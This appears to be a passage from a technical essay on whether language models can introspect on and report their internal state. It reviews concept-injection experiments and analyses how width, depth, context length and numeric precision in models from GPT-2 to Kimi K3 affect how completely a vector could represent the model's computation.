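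They then added a lens direction, such as the one for "lightning", while the model read the question. Across 100 concepts, the model named the right one in a majority of trials at the best strength, and it did so at the appropriate point in its reply, not earlier. The part of a concept's vector inside the J-space worked nearly as well as a pure lens direction, while the remainder rarely worked, even at several times the strength.

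The attention heads that carry J-space contents between positions seem to be essential for these reports. Switching off 1% of the heads in the relevant layers, chosen for how well their weights copy lens directions, reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. The correct reports evidently depended on a route from the planted concept to the answer and were not just lucky guesses. But the prepared opening already included the claim that the model had noticed something, so the experiment tests whether the model can name the planted concept, not whether it can notice it.

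There are simpler explanations for a model noticing an injection. According to Rubin and colleagues, Singh and colleagues argue that a model can solve some introspection tasks from cues in the text or by reacting to anything abnormal. A general reaction to strange activations would be enough for it to answer "yes" without access to their cause. Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the disturbance*, found that an injection can also make a model more inclined to say "yes". This is why the model was asked which of several sentences had changed, a question it can't answer with "yes".

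Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reached a related conclusion in *Emergent introspection in AI is content-agnostic*, that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying the concept involved. Detection takes one bit, while identifying one of 100 equally likely concepts takes about 6.6 bits. The format of the planted vector may also matter. Most of a concept vector's variance lies outside the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues found that this part rarely leads the model to name the concept correctly, though it might still be unusual enough for the model to notice.

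Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues showing that a model's accurate reports of an internal signal may rely on other information correlated with it. Training on cases where researchers had intervened on the signal itself reduced this reliance. So a model that describes its state correctly in normal use may be inferring it from the text, as an outside observer could.

### Reporting how an answer came about

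The planted items in these experiments are concepts or locations. Most of the numbers in the full forward state are attention patterns and MLP activations, which process such items, and there is much less evidence that models can report those numbers.

The lens sometimes shows words about what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying an unrelated sentence. Claude copied the sentence perfectly, but the concept appeared in the lens in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" appeared in 82%. In the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither the "fail" words nor "damn" appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

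The researchers tentatively read this as a sign that the model monitors its own thinking. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the failure itself evokes the words, since the instruction not to think of something might be enough to do so. Even if their reading is right, the model would be registering that it had failed, and there is no sign that it registers how.

When models do explain their methods, the explanation can be wrong. Dehaene and Naccache recall earlier work at Anthropic in which a language model's account of how it adds numbers had little to do with the procedure researchers found inside it. People, too, often give confident but mistaken accounts of their own decisions. A model can learn the textbook method of addition from the many written descriptions of it. But hardly any text describes which of the model's attention heads draw on which digits, and the lens directions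 correspond to words, so the model may have no way to state such a fact.

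## Does scaling bring a complete self-representation nearer?

Whether scaling brings a model's vectors closer to a complete account of the computation around them depends on which dimensions grow, since each affects the two counts differently. The largest open-weight model of 2026 has over 20,000 times as many weights as GPT-2 small, but that ratio alone doesn't show whether its vectors come closer. Spivack's argument that no scale is enough doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns a system's answers about every possible state rather than its current one.

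| Doubling the... | Number count | Information count |
|---|---|---|
| Width | no change | halves |
| Depth | doubles | no change |
| Context length | doubles for short texts, nearly quadruples for long ones | doubles |
| Bits per number | no change | halves |

A falling count means the vector is larger relative to the state. The width row assumes that designers add attention heads and keep the head size the same.

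### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) has 126 layers, a width of 16,384 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and was by far the biggest open-weight model at its release in July 2026, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The largest Chinese models before it were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, with 1.6 trillion weights each, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026).

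The dimensions of the two 2026 models come from DeepSeek's technical report and Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. Both models keep more than one vector per position, and the "vector" in the table includes all of them. The last column assumes 16 bits per number.

| Model | Layers | Numbers in the vector | Context | Number count | Arbitrary tokens that fit | Information count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
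| GPT-2 small | 12 | 768 | 1,024 | 221,000 | 787 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 2,048 | 3.5 million | 12,600 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 131,072 | 8.6 billion | 15,400 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 4 × 7,168 | 1,048,576 | 1.4 billion | 27,000 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 9 × 7,168 | 1,048,576 | 22 billion | 60,000 | 18 |

GPT-3's vector is the only one in the table with enough nominal bits for every possible text the model accepts. It is 16 times as wide as GPT-2 small's, while the context is only twice as long. GPT-3's number count is still higher, mainly because the model has eight times as many layers. The figure of 3.5 million is slightly high because half of those layers use sparse attention, but the true value is at least 2.8 million.

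Llama 3.1 405B is a third wider than GPT-3 and accepts texts 64 times as long, so its information count went back up. The longer context also accounts for most of the jump in its number count. For a text of 1,000 tokens, GPT-3 computes enough numbers to fill about 1.3 million vectors, and Llama 3.1 405B enough to fill about 1.4 million.

The 2026 models don't follow this pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's context is eight times as long as Llama's, but its count is lower, at 5.6 billion even if we compare the state with only one of its four streams. Its attention takes much less computation. In about half of the layers, each compressed entry represents 128 tokens. In the rest, each entry represents four tokens, and each head attends to at most 1,024 entries plus the most recent 128 tokens.

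A small component called the indexer chooses those 1,024 entries by scoring every candidate, so the quadratic term returns at this step. The indexer has 64 heads and adds their scores together. The figure of 5.6 billion includes only the combined scores, and counting each head's scores separately would raise it to about 42 billion.

Kimi K3 has full attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces attention patterns with a fixed-size memory, as Gated DeltaNet does. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 96 heads of 128 numbers for these layers. If each head's memory is a 128-by-128 matrix, one layer updates about 1.6 million numbers at every token. Over the full context, the state is about 190 billion times the size of a 7,168-number vector, with 177 billion coming from the 24 full-attention layers and 16 billion from the memories.

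In November, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. According to Raschka, it keeps the 69 layers and replaces the other 24 with sparse attention, in which an indexer picks up to 2,048 earlier positions for each query. At the same context length, this lowers the number count from 190 billion to about 20 billion, most of which is the memories. The information count doesn't change, because the same texts are possible and the vectors are no larger. The number count fell because the model computes less, so the change didn't make it easier to identify the text from a vector.

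From GPT-2 small to Kimi K3, the number of arbitrary tokens that fit in the vector grew 76-fold, while the context grew 1,024-fold. Ordinary text needs fewer bits per token. At 3 bits per token, Kimi K3's nine vectors have enough nominal bits for about 340,000 tokens, a third of its context.

### How designers choose depth and width

Developers choose a model's shape so that it predicts text well for a given amount of training compute, and how much one vector can hold affects that choice only indirectly. In *Limits to Depth Efficiencies of Self-Attention* (2020), Levine and colleagues argued that extra layers are no longer worth adding beyond a depth that depends on the width. They estimated that GPT-3 was too deep for its size, and that a model with a trillion weights should be about 30,000 numbers wide.

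Six years later, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, gave a simple account of the trade-off. They argue that two parts of a trained model's loss, its average prediction error, depend on its shape:

loss = a/d + c/L + terms that don't depend on shape

The a/d term comes from superposition, because features that share a vector interfere with one another, and this interference shrinks as the width d grows. The c/L term comes from depth. Liu and Gore think that many layers do similar work and that their errors partly average out, so adding layers reduces the error.

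A dense model has about N = 12d²L weights, so doubling the width costs four times as many weights, while doubling the depth costs twice as many. If N is fixed, we can write L as N/(12d²) and find the width with the lowest loss, which gives

d/L = a/(2c).

The best ratio of width to depth is therefore the same at every size. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the fit gives about 64. Width and depth then both grow as the cube root of the number of weights, so a model with eight times as many weights should be twice as wide and twice as deep. For a short text of fixed length, the larger model's number count doubles and its information count halves, so on this theory ordinary scaling moves the two measures in opposite directions.

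*The Depth Delusion* (Fahim and Karim, 2026) fits a different rule to 30 models with 17 million to 7 billion weights. In this fit, the best width grows as training compute to the power 0.34, and the best depth as compute to the power 0.12. A thousand times more compute would then make a model about 10 times wider but only 2.3 times deeper, which is better for both counts than growing width and depth in fixed proportion. The most direct evidence is that a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion weights did worse than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. Its loss was higher by 0.12 nats (about 0.17 bits) per token, which is probably too much for the 7% difference in size to explain.

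The question isn't settled. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression (2025)* notes that developers often scale width and depth in fixed proportion, although existing theory couldn't show that this makes the best use of compute. Liu and Gore have since argued that it does, but their argument rests on a formula they fitted to a few model families.

The ratio of width to number of layers also matters little for performance. In the Chinchilla fit, any ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. All five models in the table fall in that range, from 64 for GPT-2 small to 130 for Llama 3.1 405B, if we use the width of a single vector. At a fixed number of weights, moving from a ratio of 20 to 180 would double the width and cut the number of layers to less than a quarter. So a designer could make the vectors larger relative to the computation with little effect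 on performance.

Mixtures of experts have made the largest open models bigger without making their vectors wider. Both 2026 models have a basic width of 7,168, less than half that of Llama 3.1 405B. By Liu and Gore's formula, a dense model with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights and a width-to-depth ratio of 64 would have about 385 layers and a width of 24,600. But Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion weights for each token, and a dense model of that size would have about 128 layers and a width of 8,200, which is much closer to Kimi K3's actual shape.

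### Widening the stream on its own

In Liu and Gore's formula, limited width accounts for twice as much of the loss as limited depth when the model has the best shape. Designers still don't add more width, because every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the stream would have to grow with it. Several recent designs enlarge the stream but keep the layers the same size.

In *Residual Matrix Transformers*, Mak and Flanigan (2025) replaced the residual vector with a matrix. To store a result, a layer multiplies it by a short learned vector called a key and adds the resulting matrix to the stream. To retrieve a result, a layer multiplies the stream by its own key. If two results are stored under the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), they occupy separate rows, and a layer can retrieve either one exactly. A third result stored under the key (0.7, 0.7) spreads across both rows and mixes with the other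 two. Longer keys give the matrix more rows, which makes room for more results.

Enlarging the matrix adds few weights and little computation because each layer still takes in as many numbers as before. For a model with the dimensions of GPT-2 medium, doubling the width of an ordinary transformer's stream doubles the number of weights and raises the computation by about 94%. In the matrix design, doubling the size of the stream raises each by less than 1%.

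The researchers trained versions of a GPT-2-small-sized model with streams of 384 to 4,096 numbers, and the loss fell with every increase. The 4,096-number version reached the final loss of the 768-number version with 25% fewer training tokens. With 768 numbers, the matrix model did about as well as an ordinary transformer (a training loss of 3.42 compared with 3.43), so the benefit came from the larger stream, not the new way of storing results.

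For the 4,096-number version at full context, the number count would be about 61,000 and the information count 0.24, compared with 221,000 and 1.3 for GPT-2 small. But the largest models in the experiments had only 405 million weights. Although the matrix design needed 58% less computation to reach the ordinary transformer's loss, it took 4% longer, because each training step ran at little more than half the speed.

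Hyper-connections, the several-stream design in DeepSeek's V4 models, rest on a similar idea. DeepSeek writes one update as

X′ = BX + C·F(AX),

where X holds the four streams, F is an attention or MLP block, A mixes the streams into one input, C distributes the output among them and B mixes the old contents. *Depth Memory (2026)* points out that C acts like a key for storing a result and A like a key for retrieving one. With four streams, these keys have only four entries, so the model can keep at most four results completely separate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes to its streams 122 times at each position.

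The original version of hyper-connections was hard to train at scale because nothing limited the mixing matrix B. A signal passes through many such matrices in sequence, so small amplifications multiply. In a model with 27 billion weights, Xie and colleagues found that together the matrices could amplify a signal by a factor of almost 3,000, and the loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 training steps. Their constrained version keeps B's entries non-negative and makes every row and column sum to one, so B can only average the streams. This reduced the largest amplification to a factor of about 1.6.

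The constrained model reached a loss 0.021 lower than an ordinary model and scored 51.0, compared with 43.8, on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. But the constraint might limit how much earlier content the four streams can keep separate. Xie and colleagues note that repeated averaging tends to mix the streams more and more. If the mixing is strong, what an early layer wrote to one stream will have spread almost evenly over all four by the last layer, so the streams will hold four copies of it instead of four different results.

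Kimi K3 uses attention residuals, which let a layer draw directly on earlier layers' outputs. The model sums the updates within each block of 12 layers and keeps the totals. Before every attention and MLP sublayer, a learned query scores these totals, the token's embedding and the sum so far in the current block, and the model mixes them according to the scores. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that the last layers mix at most nine vectors. Raschka puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% when the model runs.

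A layer near the top of Kimi K3 can therefore put most of its weight on the total for layers 13 to 24. This makes results from earlier layers easier to read than they would be from a single running sum, though each total still combines 24 updates.

In all three designs, each block still receives an input of ordinary width. An identifying representation therefore benefits fully from a wider stream, but a readable one benefits only to the extent that different layers retrieve different parts.

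Kimi K3 would need to keep about 158 vectors per position to have enough nominal bits for any text of a million tokens. These vectors would take up only 2.3 megabytes, and a model generating text needs them for just one position at a time. Moving the data would be a bigger problem. Xie and colleagues calculate that a block in an ordinary transformer reads 2d numbers to maintain its stream, while one with s streams reads about (5s + 1)d before any optimisation. That is 21d for four streams and 791d for 158. Even with enough vectors, training would have to favour storing the whole text in them.

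### Fewer bits per number

Developers have been moving towards lower precision, which makes the information count worse. For GPT-2 small, the count is 0.65 with 32-bit numbers, 1.3 with 16-bit numbers and 2.6 with 8-bit numbers.

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to run with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Neither count includes the weights, so their precision doesn't matter here. The 8-bit activations would raise the information count from 18 to 35 if the model also stored its residual vectors in 8 bits. But models often round only the inputs to matrix multiplications and keep the running sum at higher precision. Xie and colleagues, for instance, hold the four streams in a 16-bit format.

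In that case, the sum can preserve a difference between two texts that is too small to survive rounding at the next layer. A later layer may still recover the difference, because it rescales the sum before rounding it again and may place the two values on different sides of a rounding step. An outside decoder with access to the full sum can use 16 bits per number, while the model's layers can use only about 8 at a time, so low-precision arithmetic can widen the gap between identifying and readable representations.

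The 16-bit format that Xie and colleagues use, bfloat16, devotes half its bits to a number's scale rather than its precision, and just above 1 its steps are 1/128. Meyer and colleagues assumed steps of 1/1,024 when they calculated that one input vector of Llama 3.2 1B could distinguish at most about 1,970 arbitrary tokens. With steps of 1/128, the limit falls to about 1,600. Losing three bits of precision lowers the limit by less than a fifth because the formula depends on the logarithm of the step size.

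Lower precision may reduce capacity even less in practice. The best search so far stored about 1.4 bits per number in a vector of Llama 3.1 8B, far less than even an 8-bit format allows. If interference between features sets that limit, halving the precision might barely change it. If the search succeeded by exploiting very small differences, capacity could drop sharply. Repeating the cramming experiments with vectors rounded to 8 and 4 bits would show which explanation is right.

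DeepSeek and Moonshot also use low precision outside the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 stores most of each cache entry at 8 bits per number and runs its indexer at 4 bits. This shrinks the state in bytes without changing how many numbers it contains. If the stream stays at 16 bits while everything around it drops to 8, the ratio of state to vector in bytes halves.

### Does the readable part keep up?

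A readable representation has to grow with the number of facts about the state, so the total count of numbers in the state is the better guide to how large the representation would need to be. From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B, that count grew about 3,200-fold at full context, including the growth in width. If GPT-3's vectors had 25 active directions in the J-space, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's do, Llama 3.1 405B's would need 80,000 to keep pace. Linear decoders could extract at most 16,384 independent values from its vector.

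The cramming experiments give some idea of how usable capacity grows with model size. Llama 3.1 8B's vector is twice as wide as Llama 3.2 1B's, and Kuratov and colleagues stored 2.3 times as many bits in it. In the stricter test by Tarasov and colleagues, the larger model reproduced 3.6 times as much text. The larger model is also deeper, so it computes nearly four times as many numbers for a short text. Usable capacity therefore grew more slowly than the model's computed state or, at best, at about the same rate. These two models are a small sample, and the tests measured stored text, not facts about the model's own state.

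The most information a token of text can carry has hardly grown, from 15.6 bits in GPT-2 to 17.3 bits in Kimi K3, which has a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens. Vectors have grown much more, so a larger model needs more text to write one out. The "arbitrary tokens that fit" figures in the table also give the number of tokens needed to spell out a vector's nominal contents, which rises from 787 for GPT-2 small to 15,400 for Llama 3.1 405B. Longer contexts leave room for longer reports, but every token of a report adds to the state that has to be reported.

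Models can also read their past states from the key-value cache, which has become smaller. For every token, Llama 3.1 405B caches about as many numbers as 16 of its residual stream vectors contain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro caches a little over half a vector's worth, excluding its short window of recent tokens and the indexer's keys. At full context, its cache contains about an eighth as many numbers as Llama's, for a text eight times as long. DeepSeek estimates that the cache needs about 2% of the memory that a common design would use. The model can read much further back, but the record of what it computed is coarser. In the most heavily compressed layers, the cache holds the equivalent of four numbers for each earlier token.

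Developers partly make up for this by keeping the model's reasoning as text. Moonshot AI's instructions for Kimi K3 include an example in which a user asks for three random numbers. The model lists five in its reasoning and gives the first three. When the user then asks which other two it had in mind, it should name them correctly if the software has passed the earlier reasoning back to it. The answer accurately reports an earlier stage of the process, but the model gets it from the saved text. Without that text, the model would have only the three numbers in its reply and would probably have to guess the other two.

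Training can also change which contents a model could report, without making the model larger. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the J-space in the same situations even when nobody interrupted, and the model behaved better. Removing these contents undid most of the improvement. Developers could perhaps use similar training to make facts about a model's own processing easier for it to report. The experiment changed what the J-space contained but doesn't show that its capacity grew.

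To find out whether reportable content grows with scale, researchers would need to apply the same lens to several sizes of one model family trained on the same data, and compare the number of active directions with each model's width and depth. The comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B can't show this, because the two models differ in much more than size.

Models with wider streams would need an adapted lens. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the lens would have to cover all four streams at once. If researchers applied it only to the mixture that one block takes in, they could miss information that a later block reads.
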